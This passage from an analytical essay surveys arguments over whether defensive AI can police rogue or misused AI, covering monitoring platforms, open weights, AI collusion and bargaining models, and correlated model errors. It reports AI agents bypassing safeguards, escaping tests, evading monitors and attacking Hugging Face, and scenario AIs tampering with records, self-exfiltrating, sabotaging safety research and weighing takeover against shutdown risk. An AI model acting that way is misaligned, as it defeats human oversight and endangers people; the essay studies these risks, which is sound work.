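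His answer was to use AI for defence. Fortune (2023) gives his example of fake, AI-generated content, which he thought people could fight with new systems for verifying themselves and genuine material. If a news organisation attaches a reliable digital signature to its real videos, viewers can verify them without a detector that keeps up with every new kind of fake. Verification does not work against the worst kinds of misuse, because checking who made a virus does not protect anyone from it.

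Andreessen supports only the misuse claim. He does not argue that good AIs would defeat a rogue AI, because he doesn't expect one. In an essay on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, he describes AI as a computer program that people own and control like any other technology. But people can own an AI without controlling it. OpenAI owned the test agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and it had not authorised the attack.

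Bengio gave a more general answer in his own interview with The Hub. He said that earlier technologies were inherently subservient to people because they could not think for themselves, but that developers are now building tools that may have more power than their makers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was on LeCun's side in the Toronto debate, held a view closer to Andreessen's. She thought bad actors were the only plausible route to an existential threat, and doubted even that, because an attack would have to get through the many layers of institutions and technology that protect society.

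Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, which would generally benefit from the light regulation he recommends. He also presented AI as a contest that the West had to win against China. Yoshua Bengio responded to the argument that it is too late to control AI because the technology is already out. He said this might be true of the scientific principles, but that it would not justify leaving everything to commercial and military competition. He added that even an imperfect rule is worth having if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

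### Bengio's defensive laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) rejected the optimists' conclusion but also wanted to use AI for defence. He proposed a multilateral network of research laboratories, overseen by public institutions, that would study how to build safe AI and defend against dangerous AI. He counted a powerful AI as rogue if it carried out harmful goals, whether or not a person intended the harm, so the laboratories would prepare for both misuse and AIs with their own aims.

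In this form of policing, governments deliberately create the police. LeCun and Andreessen expected enough defence to emerge as good people and companies adopted AI. Bengio did not think competition would produce it, because a company that makes the world safer receives only a small part of the benefit. Spreading the work across several countries also fits his wider demand that no single person, company or government be able to abuse advanced AI.

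To study defence against the most capable systems, the laboratories in this proposal would need systems of similar ability, which currently belong to a few companies. A defensive AI could also turn out to have aims that its makers did not intend, which is the problem that makes defenders necessary. Bengio's emphasis on research into safe AI partly answers this, but the laboratories would have to learn how to build a trustworthy defender before anyone relied on it, and that could take longer than the companies take to build something dangerous.

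Bengio later tried to avoid some of this problem by changing the kind of AI that does the guarding. *Introducing LawZero* describes the nonprofit he founded in 2025, which aims to build an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world. Developers could use it to estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Such an AI is much closer to Drexler's question-answering systems than to a police force of agents. It could stop a dangerous agent only if the agent's owners had installed it and the agent could not get around it.

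### Zuckerberg's case for open weights

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a different version of the argument in a July 2024 essay in favour of releasing model weights for anyone to download. CJR, a journalism magazine, quotes his view that in a world where AI is widely deployed, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors." He reasoned that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can run more of them because they have more computing power.

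This argument can hold even if good people and criminals have the same AI model. An institution with 100 times as much computing power as a criminal group can run about 100 times as many copies of it. In the toy model, the institution could withstand an attack advantage *k* of up to 100 if it used all of its computing power for defence, and up to 5 if it used a twentieth.

This argument is specifically about misuse by small groups. It does not apply if the bad actor is a large government or company, or if a rogue AI gains control of a leading developer's computers, because the rogue would then be one of the larger actors. Zuckerberg's essay treated unintended harm separately. He thought open models should be safer in this respect too, because many outsiders can examine them, not because other AIs would fight them.

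Bengio agreed that open models had done a lot of good and thought that, for the time being, releasing them might still help safety more than it harmed it, since it let academics study them. But he compared publishing the weights of a much more capable system to publishing the genetic sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. Bengio also made three technical points about misuse:

- An attacker can find ways around a model's safeguards much more easily with the weights in hand.
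- A developer can fix a newly discovered weakness in a closed model, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.
- Someone can train an open model further and bring out dangerous abilities that its developer never saw.

He also rejected the idea that open weights would spread power very widely. Adapting a model takes expertise, and the cost of training the most advanced ones was growing so fast that only a few organisations would be able to afford it. He preferred to put representatives of the public on their boards and give trusted researchers supervised access to the code.

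Meta's commercial position made openness easier for it than for most of its competitors. Open weights let rivals copy and adapt a company's main product, which is a large part of why most leading AI companies keep their weights private (Fortune, 2025). Zuckerberg had said that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to its models. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as AI approached superintelligence, a significant change from his position a year earlier.

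Zuckerberg returned to open models in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta trained its open Glimmer models by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, in this case Meta's proprietary Muse Spark. The article suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because Meta keeps the larger model to itself, people outside the company do not have the equal access that Zuckerberg assumed in his 2024 argument.

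### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in late 2023 that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. He calls this *defensive acceleration*. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, divide his programme into four kinds of technology:

| Kind of defence | Examples |
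|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Better fortifications, satellite internet that keeps working in a crisis |
| Biological | Faster vaccine development, cleaner indoor air |
| Cyber | Software and hardware with fewer weaknesses |
| Information | Tools that help people recognise scams and falsehoods |

Most of these defences work against both misuse and rogue AI because they do not depend on who is attacking. Suppose each person with a new airborne disease infects three others on average. One case would lead to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air prevents 70% of infections, each person infects only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out, whether it began with a terrorist, an AI or an animal. The same measures would not stop a disease that each person would otherwise spread to ten others, since each would still infect three. Builders would therefore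 have to install more protection than known diseases require, as Drexler also recommended.

Buterin was less confident than LeCun that the competitors would stay level. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a worst case in which progress comes in a sudden step. Whoever makes the first great discovery, perhaps in nanotechnology or algorithmic efficiency, uses it to make the next ones before anyone else and then takes over. He doubted that the leading projects would stay close to one another in such an unpredictable environment. This is one reason to invest in putting defences in place before such a step happens.

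In January 2025 Buterin went further. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that he thought superintelligence might be only five years away. He also thought that a good outcome was not automatic and that accelerating the good would not be enough, according to the site. He called for liability rules and regulation. He and Andreessen are both often called techno-optimists, but Buterin takes the possibility of rogue AI seriously and does not expect ordinary technological progress to deal with it.

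Buterin's most detailed discussion of a rogue attack is *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a forecast by Kokotajlo and others in which AI wipes out humanity by 2030 in one of two endings. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers of attack while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. If AI can transform the physical world within a few years, he argued, other people's AIs should be able to improve air filters, disease detection and computer security in that time. He considered biological weapons, hacking and superhuman persuasion, and concluded that none was certain to succeed.

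Buterin's discussion of hacking included a graph in which the number of bugs per thousand lines of code falls between 1990 and 2025. This is encouraging, but an attacker cares about the total number of bugs within reach. If the rate falls tenfold while the amount of code grows a hundredfold, there are ten times as many bugs to find. His argument is stronger for important systems that people could keep small and check thoroughly than for software in general.

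Buterin's reply gives good reason to doubt a forecast of near-certain defeat, but it does not show that an attack would probably fail. A rogue AI could try several methods, and it could wait until the defences were at their weakest. His case is strongest as an argument for building the defences early.

Buterin also has financial ties to this field through Balvi, a fund he founded that pays for work on infectious disease. He thanks its volunteers for their comments on the essay. In April 2026, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated Guillaume Verdon, the head of the computing company Extropic, on whether anyone can or should steer the progress of AI.

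### Nvidia and the executives in 2026

By September 2026, companies were applying the slogan, previously used in debates about future AI, to products for controlling existing agents. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents, although companies had publicly revealed only dozens. Models had tried to bypass their safeguards, escape from test environments and evade monitoring. In response, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced an open-source platform for monitoring AI agents and, if necessary, quarantining them. More than 100 other companies took part.

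Executives and researchers told Bomey and Sabin that they wanted AI to help design safeguards, investigate and stop rogue agents, secure computer systems and build safer training environments. This is clearly a version of the rogue claim, unlike most of the statements from 2023 and 2024. One executive explained why people cannot simply write better rules. Parents who want to keep a teenager at home might forbid leaving through the doors, windows or garage, but they would not think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. An AI might think of more of these possibilities than a person could.

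Huang's confidence depended on AI safety being an engineering problem. "We all need to hope that it's an engineering problem," he told CNBC, because otherwise nobody could solve it. LeCun had assumed that it was one when he made his comparison with turbojets. Huang inferred from the companies' decision to keep advancing that they believed they could solve it, but their belief is weak evidence, since they also have commercial reasons to continue.

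A monitoring platform is a sensible response to frequent, small incidents. If agents misbehave 20,000 times and monitors stop 99% of the attempts, 200 still succeed. Companies can probably repair the damage and improve the monitors. The same success rate would be inadequate if even one of the 200 could cause a permanent loss of control. The platform also could not stop an agent that copied itself to computers without the software. Bomey and Sabin note that some security teams are already overwhelmed and that not every company can adopt new defensive tools quickly.

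Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI agents run on, would profit from this kind of defence. A market analyst quoted in the article said that running security agents alongside working agents creates new demand for computing power. A company that gave every agent a monitor of the same size would need about twice as much. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike have also introduced AI models for cyber defence. These companies have a reason to exaggerate how well AI can police AI, but they have more practical experience than most of their critics, and customers can test whether the tools catch real intrusions.

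### Four layers instead of one guardian

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan do not expect AI defenders to be sufficient. According to Origo, their approach has four layers. The first is alignment, but they warn against relying on it because a system may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. As a second layer, developers should limit what the system can do, for example by running it without access to the open internet and monitoring it as it works. The third layer is defensive AI. The fourth is plans and backup systems for restoring essential services after a successful attack, which people already use in ordinary cybersecurity.

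The scheme covers both misuse and rogue AI, although the first two layers are less useful against a criminal who runs a model without restrictions. Its strength depends on how independently the layers fail. If each layer stops 90% of the serious attacks that reach it, only one attack in 10,000 gets through all four. But a shared flaw limits the benefit, as it does with Drexler's critics. If 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all four layers share, at least one in 100 gets through, about a hundred times as many.

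Recovery plans are probably the most independent layer, since engineers can restart a power station with paper instructions and spare parts, without AI. They are also the least useful against the worst outcomes, because people cannot use them if a rogue AI has taken lasting control of the institutions that would carry them out.

### Naam's plural AI

Ramez Naam, a clean-energy investor who worked at Microsoft for thirteen years, returned to the case for wide access in a November 2026 interview. He says that being born under a dictatorship in Egypt made him fear concentrated power more than dispersed power. He supports the misuse claim directly, arguing that if defenders everywhere have good AI, they can make their own websites and systems more secure without waiting for a central authority to protect them.

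Naam wants developers to use one another's models as checks against rogue AI, but he focuses mostly on preventing a single company or government from controlling everyone else. He says several competing companies with closed models are already much safer than one, and that open models add further protection. He also expects competition to last, because customers can change AI providers far more easily than they could change operating systems. Easy switching should help prevent a commercial monopoly, but it doesn't guarantee that companies' best unreleased models will be equally capable.

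Naam read out a warning from Pope Alexander VI, who wrote in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and that the presses therefore had to be controlled. Naam thought the pope was right to fear for the Church, but not for the world. The story is a good reason to be suspicious when powerful people say that a technology is too dangerous for others to have, but they may still be right in a particular case. Governments also restrict access to smallpox virus, and few people think they do so only to protect their power.

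He also argued that keeping a model's weights private does not prevent misuse, because many current cyberattacks come from people who have tricked commercial models into ignoring their safeguards. Bengio had already acknowledged that closed models can be abused this way. They disagree about how much it matters that a company can repair a closed model or cut off a customer, and about whether the benefit of open weights to defenders is worth losing that control.

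Naam would change his mind if one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction, which is a clearer condition than anything LeCun or Andreessen offered. But it leaves out some of the dangers his critics worry about most. Several models that are harmless separately could be dangerous together, and a system could permanently take power from people without killing them. If evidence of an extinction risk appeared only after a model's weights were public, nobody could take the model back. Developers would therefore have to look for that evidence before each release, so Naam's position would require some of the careful testing that supporters of tighter control want.

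## The case that rival AIs would combine

Naam's condition for changing his mind is about a single AI model. Some critics worry more that several AIs with different aims would make a deal that leaves people out.

Yudkowsky made this argument in two short points of *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's numbered list from 2022 of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 34, he expects superintelligent AIs to bargain by reasoning about one another's code. People cannot do this reliably, so they could not take part. He thinks that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, the natural outcome would be for them to cooperate with each other but not with people.

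Yudkowsky's point 35 is about attempts to set AIs against each other. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer does not know what the checker wants, but it can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design. A superhuman checker could see that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

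He says human-level intelligences could not verify such a commitment, so supporters of the balance-of-power argument can accept point 35 and still argue for using weaker AIs to check one another. The disagreement is then about how long people could rely on those weaker systems, and whether people would notice when the checks stopped working.

### How AIs could make binding deals

The computer engineer Wei Dai had described one way for AIs to make such a deal much earlier. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and work with incomplete information about each other. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs, but a larger company finds it harder to make its staff serve its owners. Dai thought that AIs could merge without this drawback, in four steps:

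1. The two AIs agree on a weighted average of their goals.
2. They build a third AI to pursue it.
3. Each of them checks the new AI during construction.
4. They transfer all their information and property to it.

He thought checking a new AI while building it would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The two sides could also build it at a site they can both monitor, and gradually hand over their resources to it, so that neither has to trust the other.

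The AIs may find it hard to agree on an average of their values. Suppose the new AI values staples and paperclips equally, but can make three paperclips with the resources needed for one staple. It will make only paperclips, and the AI that wanted staples will get nothing from the merger. The two could divide the resources in advance instead, but they would still have to bargain over the division.

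Dai suggested that a society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only a singleton was left. AIs that could not merge might each rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, but they might need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done so. In that case the process could stop at two large blocs, because no third party would be left.

An example from a later discussion of Dai's ideas shows why enforcement matters. Country A has a 90% chance of defeating country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B unless the die shows a ten. But if it shows a ten, A can attack anyway, so B's chance of defeat rises from 90% to 99%. B therefore refuses to roll, and the two countries may fight a war that both would rather avoid. Two AIs could each save the $1 trillion by jointly building a successor to enforce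 the result.

Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, drew two conclusions from this. The first was a reply to Hanson, who had compared a future with much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills, so they mainly need a country that respects their property. Hanson hoped people could live comfortably if the robots used the same law among themselves as with people. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. This is a serious problem for the rivalry version of the balance-of-power argument, in which each AI defends the common rules because it depends on them too.

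Dai also concluded that an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down could probably not merge with one that refuses correction. If merging is a large competitive advantage, the AIs that people can control will fall behind, and the share of reliable systems will shrink even if no reliable system changes sides.

The argument has to assume that AIs can find out what other AIs want. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023), a question on an online forum, challenges this assumption. Today's AIs do not have their goals written down in readable form, so reading another AI's code might be like two people trying to build trust by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai replied that AIs could still negotiate over a successor with compromise values, and that the closest human equivalent might be having and raising children together. He thought AIs with simple aims would find this easier,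 which is bad news because human values are complicated. In the earlier discussion, another sceptic pointed out that software can copy itself and hide, so an AI that breaks a promise may be harder to punish than a person.

These are good reasons to doubt that the AIs of the next few years could merge as Dai describes, but weaker reasons to doubt that superintelligent AIs could, since they might find a way to read one another's goals. They could then share that method with people, but they would have no obvious reason to include people in the deal.

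### Deals without shared code

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis finds the arguments about code plausible but unnecessary. He also describes a related argument that very good reasoners think so much alike that they can cooperate without communicating. For example, two criminals who know each other well might separately invent the same alibi, while a third who knows them less well invents a different one and gets caught. The first two did not set out to betray him, but they could predict only each other.

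His own, simpler argument is that AIs would find it much easier to communicate with each other than with people, and that a negotiation favours those who can take part in it most often. If two AIs exchange an offer and a reply every second, and a human committee meets them once a day, the AIs have 86,400 rounds of bargaining between meetings.

Ruthenis imagines a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. The offer is sensible, and the first nation seriously considers it. But the two nations meet each other much more often than either meets the tribe. At one meeting, the first nation hints at the tribe's offer to win a small concession. The second nation becomes suspicious, works out what the tribe is planning, and makes a better offer. The two nations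 divide the land between them, although neither is any more loyal to the other than before.

This version applies even without superintelligence, as long as each AI can get more from the other than from people and the two can talk. Drexler's conditions against collusion include limits on communication for this reason. But people have to make those limits work, and OpenAI's test agents got around theirs before the attack on Hugging Face.

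A critic of Ruthenis replied that he had left out the best version of the opposing argument. AIs partly aligned with humanity could form a coalition around what they have in common, as the Allies did in the Second World War. The misaligned AIs might then form their own coalition, held together only by need. If this is right, people would have capable allies to bargain for them at machine speed. Ruthenis assumes that nobody has managed to build such allies, so his argument damages the rivalry version much more than the policing version.

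### When dividing the human share pays

An example with invented numbers shows when such a deal would be worth making. Two AIs each hold 45% of the world's resources, and people hold the other 10%. Neither AI cares about people. If the AIs take the human share and divide it equally, each ends up with half of what survives the fight. If victory is certain, both AIs gain from attacking as long as the fight destroys less than 10% of the world's resources.

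If victory is uncertain, the AIs gain by fighting only if their chance of winning is greater than their share of resources. If their chance is 90%, the same as their share, and they lose everything in defeat, each can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45. That is what each already has, so they gain nothing even if the fight uses up no resources. A much stronger side's chance of winning is probably higher than its share, so most rows of the table assume a 98% chance.

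| Circumstances of the attack | What each AI can expect | Better than 45? |
|---|---|---|
| Victory is certain and nothing is destroyed | 50 | Yes |
| 98% chance of victory, 2% destroyed | 48.0 | Yes |
| 98% chance of victory, 10% destroyed | 44.1 | No |
| 98% chance of victory, 2% destroyed, then a 10% chance that the partner takes everything | 43.2 | No |

The last row covers each AI's fear that its partner will attack it next. Once people have lost their share, each AI is the other's only rival. With a 98% chance of victory and 2% destroyed, attacking people stops being worthwhile if it adds more than about a 6% chance of losing everything to the partner. Cheating over the human share matters much less. An AI whose partner kept that whole share could still expect about 43, so the joint attack is worthwhile if the chance of a fair division is above 37%. The AIs therefore need to be far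 more confident that they will not attack each other than that they will divide the gains fairly. A merger of the kind Dai describes would give them that confidence.

People could also offer one of the AIs 4% of the world's resources to report the plot. It would then have 49, which is better than the 48 it could expect from the plot. But the other AI could respond by offering it a larger part of the human share, raising what it could expect to just over 51 at most. To be sure of beating that offer, people would have to give up slightly more than 6% of the world's resources, leaving themselves with less than 4%. The AI would also have to believe that people would keep their promise.

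In this example, an AI does better to join the other AI against people than to join people against the other AI, because people are weak, even though they have much less to take. An AI and people together would hold 55% against the other AI's 45%, so the war would be nearly even. Suppose they win 60% of the time, the war destroys 30% of everything, and people get 15% of what is left. The AI can then expect only 0.6 × 0.7 × 85% = 35.7% of what existed before the war.

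### Colonial history and AI 2027

Kokotajlo doubts that AIs would need to cooperate very closely. In his answer to the 2023 forum question, he pointed out that Spanish conquistadors took large parts of the Americas while fighting one another. Rival European powers later divided much of Africa among themselves. A local ruler would usually have been badly mistaken to expect the rules Europeans followed with one another to protect his people.

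Local allies often did not do much better. The people of Tlaxcala helped Hernán Cortés defeat the Aztecs, their old enemies, and received some privileges in return, but they too came under Spanish rule. Siam, now Thailand, was one exception. It stayed independent partly because Britain and France found it useful as a buffer between their colonies, though it gave up a great deal of territory.

These cases show that hatred between strong powers doesn't reliably protect a weaker party, but they can't show how often AIs would behave the same way. People build AIs, own the computers they run on and can test copies of them beforehand, whereas colonised peoples had no comparable advantages over the colonists. European powers also had centuries of practice in making treaties with one another, while new AIs would have only what they had learned from people.

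AI 2027, the 2025 forecast that Buterin criticised, includes a secret bargain between AIs in its worse ending. A Chinese AI recognises the threat from a more capable American one but is too weak to resist it, so the two agree to cooperate against people. The governments later negotiate what looks like a peace agreement with the help of these AIs. The NESS (2026), the website of a New England sceptics' society, describes how the two countries combine their AIs into one under this treaty. People do not realise that the new AI inherits the aims of the two that negotiated it.

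In the same story, one AI does expose another. An older American model finds signs that its successor is sabotaging safety research, and human researchers pass the warning on. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes 6–4 to keep using the newer system despite the warning.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the forecast's publisher, AI Futures Project, describes a more complicated deal. A misaligned American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, then joins forces with the leading Chinese AI. The US government orders Agent-4 and a competitor, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is on the side of people and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president has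 Agent-4 shut down anyway, but it has already sent copies of itself abroad.

The two misaligned AIs later estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they offer Elara-3 a settlement. People keep the Earth. The Chinese AI gets half of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter to manage for the United States and its allies. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. The misaligned pair get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 cares about the deaths a war would cause and they do not.

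In this scenario, people have a representative in the negotiations because Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House. This differs from what Yudkowsky expects, but it depends on one of the most capable AIs being trustworthy. The scenario's author says he is more optimistic about achieving this than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo comments that the sequence of events seems to him a bit too fast and optimistic.

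Neither story is evidence that AIs would make such a deal, because the writers chose what the AIs wanted and how well they could negotiate. AI 2027 compares predicting what such systems would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The stories are more useful for showing what a deal would require. In the later scenario, the AIs need secret communication, control of weapons and nearly a year to manufacture enough special chips for Consensus-1, and each of these gives people a chance to interfere.

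### Gradual coordination and legal rights

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks AIs will coordinate well, but that this ability will improve gradually. Current AIs cannot merge. If they slowly get better at acting together, power should also concentrate slowly. People would then see smaller harms before the worst ones and could change course. He expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. Any problem with perfect coordination would come later, and he would leave it to our smarter descendants.

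He also doubts that copies of one model would automatically act together. Developers adapt models in different ways after the main training, and even two identical copies might each care about their own future. The 2023 forum discussion considered a similar case in which people run billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann's mind as software. The person who asked the question thought most of the copies would end up working with whichever people they were closest to rather than combining against humanity.

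Barnett's other main reply is that an AI would usually do worse by attempting a takeover than by trading within the law. War wastes resources and can end in defeat, while lawful trade can make an AI very rich. If people are weak, they are easy to defeat but have little worth taking. In the example with two AIs, if people held only 1% of the world's resources, even a certain victory would benefit the AIs only if the fight destroyed less than 1% of the total. He accepts that shared grievances might lead AIs to unite, and suggests giving them legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt.

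The model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* gives some idea of how much such rights might help. An AI earns one unit of reward in each period and values each later period 1% less than the one before. If there is a 1% chance in every period that people will shut it down, it can expect rewards worth about 50 units by cooperating. Taking over, which always succeeds in this model, brings 99 units minus whatever the AI loses in the fight. The AI should therefore attack if it would lose less than about 49 units. If a legal right reduced the chance of shutdown to 0.1%, that limit would fall to about 8 units. With no chance of shutdown, the AI would do better by cooperating even if it lost nothing in the fight.

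But the right that most reduces the AI's reason to revolt is a right not to be shut down, which would make it much harder for people to stop an AI that misbehaves. The model also covers only one AI. Its author conjectures that a single AI with a reason to attack could destabilise a world containing many.

Barnett's critics replied that gradual progress doesn't prevent AIs from eventually acting as one, and that people with enough power have often overthrown legal systems they no longer needed. Barnett puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, and thinks it may be considerably higher in the very long run. He also accepts that people might become powerless compared with AIs while keeping their property, which could still count as a takeover by Christiano's definition.

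### Bargains between AIs and people

A deal among AIs need not end in war, because people could make concessions instead. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, starts from the observation that most conflicts never become violent. He uses a standard model in which two sides compete for a fixed amount of resources. If one side wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d*, that side can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting. Both sides prefer peace to war if its share lies between

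*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, any split that gives each side between 40% and 60% is better for both than fighting.

The model also applies to two AIs acting together against people. If the AIs have a 98% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the total, they prefer any share above 88.2% to war. They already hold 90%, so they have no reason to attack. If war would destroy only 2%, they would need about 96% to prefer peace. People could keep the peace by giving up more than 6 of their 10 percentage points, the same amount they needed to outbid the plotter. This would prevent a war, but people would lose most of what they had, and they may face new demands as the AIs become stronger.

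Goldstein does not conclude that peace is likely. He argues that war between AIs and people is relatively likely, because the usual reasons for peace may be missing:

- **The two sides may disagree about who would win.** Suppose war would destroy 20%, the AIs think they have a 70% chance of victory, and people think their own chance is 60%. The AIs want at least 56% of the resources and people want at least 48%, so no division satisfies both. Tests of AI ability do not measure the chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from.
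- **Power may shift quickly.** People have little reason to trust an agreement with AIs that will soon be strong enough to demand a new one. They may prefer to attack while they can still win, and the AIs may attack first because they expect this.
- **Limits on war may be hard to agree.** Human enemies can often settle on a border or agree to spare each other's cities without much discussion. AIs may have no cities or territory, so there may be no similar limit that both sides recognise.

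Some disputes are also about power itself. If people persuade AIs to accept an off-switch, the AIs immediately become less able to resist the next demand. People face the same problem if they allow AIs to improve themselves, because the AIs then become more powerful.

These obstacles could be smaller between AIs than between AIs and people. Two AIs with similar designs might find it easier to estimate each other's strength and recognise the same limits, which would support Yudkowsky's prediction that AIs would cooperate without people. But rapid shifts in power would affect them too. An AI that expects its partner to become twice as capable within a month has good reason to fear that the partner will turn on it once people are overpowered, and might do better to keep people strong enough to help it.

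According to *Formal Analysis*, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argued in 2025 that conflict is often the default among several parties unless they have strong ways to cooperate or trust one another. In his own paper, Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities more carefully, limiting how fast they grow, and letting AIs take part in democratic politics. The last proposal would give AIs a peaceful way to pursue their interests, but if each copy of a model had a vote, whoever ran the most copies could win elections.

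## Whether the argument assumes alignment is solved

Yudkowsky and Dai were describing deals among AIs that do not care about people. Most people who expect good AI to stop bad AI have better systems in mind, and critics reply that this assumes what the argument needs to prove. Good AIs can stop bad ones only if someone can make good AIs, which is the alignment problem. Nobody has solved it, and the balance of power was supposed to make solving it less urgent.

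Critics who call the argument circular pose a dilemma. If developers know how to make an AI that reliably does what people want, they can build all their systems that way, and there will be few rogues to stop. If they don't know how, the AIs meant to stop rogues are as likely to go wrong as the ones they are meant to stop.

Both halves of the dilemma treat alignment as all or nothing. A method might work four times out of five, or work for finding software bugs but not for running a company. Some developers might use a good method while others skip it to save money. In each case there would be rogue AIs and some other AIs that could help stop them. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument outright, but the argument's supporters have to explain how much alignment it requires.

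### Reliable enough for the job

A human police force can work even if some officers are corrupt, because the corrupt ones are a minority and do not all fail at the same time. Supporters of the policing version can similarly argue that AI defenders do not need perfect values, but must be reliable enough at defensive tasks and fail at least partly independently of one another.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak describes a fairly modest target in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He wants AIs to comply with detailed written specifications and interpret any gaps as a jury of ordinary people would, rather than love humanity or work out what is best for it. He also thinks detecting dangerous behaviour matters more than preventing it. Someone who wants an AI's help with a weapon needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection on every request. Even a mediocre monitor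 can therefore be useful, as long as it does not keep missing the same kind of request. One that detects 5% of dangerous requests, for example, has a 92% chance of detecting at least one of fifty.

Barak concedes that nobody yet knows how to make AIs comply as reliably as high-stakes uses would require. He still thinks humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, and compares it to surviving Kim Jong Un, who is estimated to have more than 50 nuclear bombs. One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* thought this part of the essay left out a great deal. The comparison makes the AI's opponents look stronger than they would be, because other countries can deter Kim, who wants to stay alive, and he cannot copy himself.

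Some defensive jobs may need less trust than others. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky considers an AI with hidden aims that might keep quiet about a software weakness in case it is useful later. But if developers trained an AI only to find and fix such weaknesses, training would have rewarded it for revealing them more than for almost anything else. Several of these AIs could also compete, with each getting credit only for weaknesses the others missed. An AI that hid a weakness would then risk a rival reporting it.

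This could produce AIs that find bugs and report them honestly but are not good in any wider sense. But training does not always give an AI the aims developers meant to reward, so a smaller version of the alignment problem remains.

### Independent and shared failures

In an invented example, ten developers each have a 20% chance of producing a system that is unreliable for defence, and the defence fails if six or more systems are unreliable. The chance that the defence fails depends heavily on whether the systems become unreliable independently of one another.

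- If the failures are independent, the defence fails with probability 0.6%.
- If one shared cause decides whether all ten systems are reliable, it fails with probability 20%, as if there were only one developer.
- If the shared cause operates 30% of the time and the failures are otherwise independent, the probability is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.6%, or about 6.4%.

As with Drexler's critics, greater numbers would barely help in the mixed case, removing at most 0.4 of the 6.4 percentage points. Halving each developer's chance of failure would reduce the total to 3%. If the shared cause operated 10% of the time instead of 30%, the total would be about 2.6%.

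The result also depends on how many reliable systems a job requires.

| The defence fails if | Independent failures | Shared cause 30% of the time | Shared cause always |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten are unreliable | 0.00001% | 6% | 20% |
| six or more are unreliable | 0.6% | 6.4% | 20% |
| two or more are unreliable | 62% | 50% | 20% |

The top row fits Drexler's example of exposing a lie, where one honest system with good evidence is enough. The bottom row fits a job like guarding ten laboratories that store a dangerous virus, if two breaches would be enough for a disaster. A shared cause makes failure less likely there, because ten independent developers create ten separate chances for something to go wrong. Policing by many AIs is therefore much more promising for exposing a rogue than for guarding targets where almost every guard has to succeed.

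### Evidence on shared mistakes

There is little direct evidence on whether AIs from different developers would become unreliable for the same reason. The best substitute is research on ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on matching job applicants to vacancies. For the multiple-choice questions, it measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

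On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

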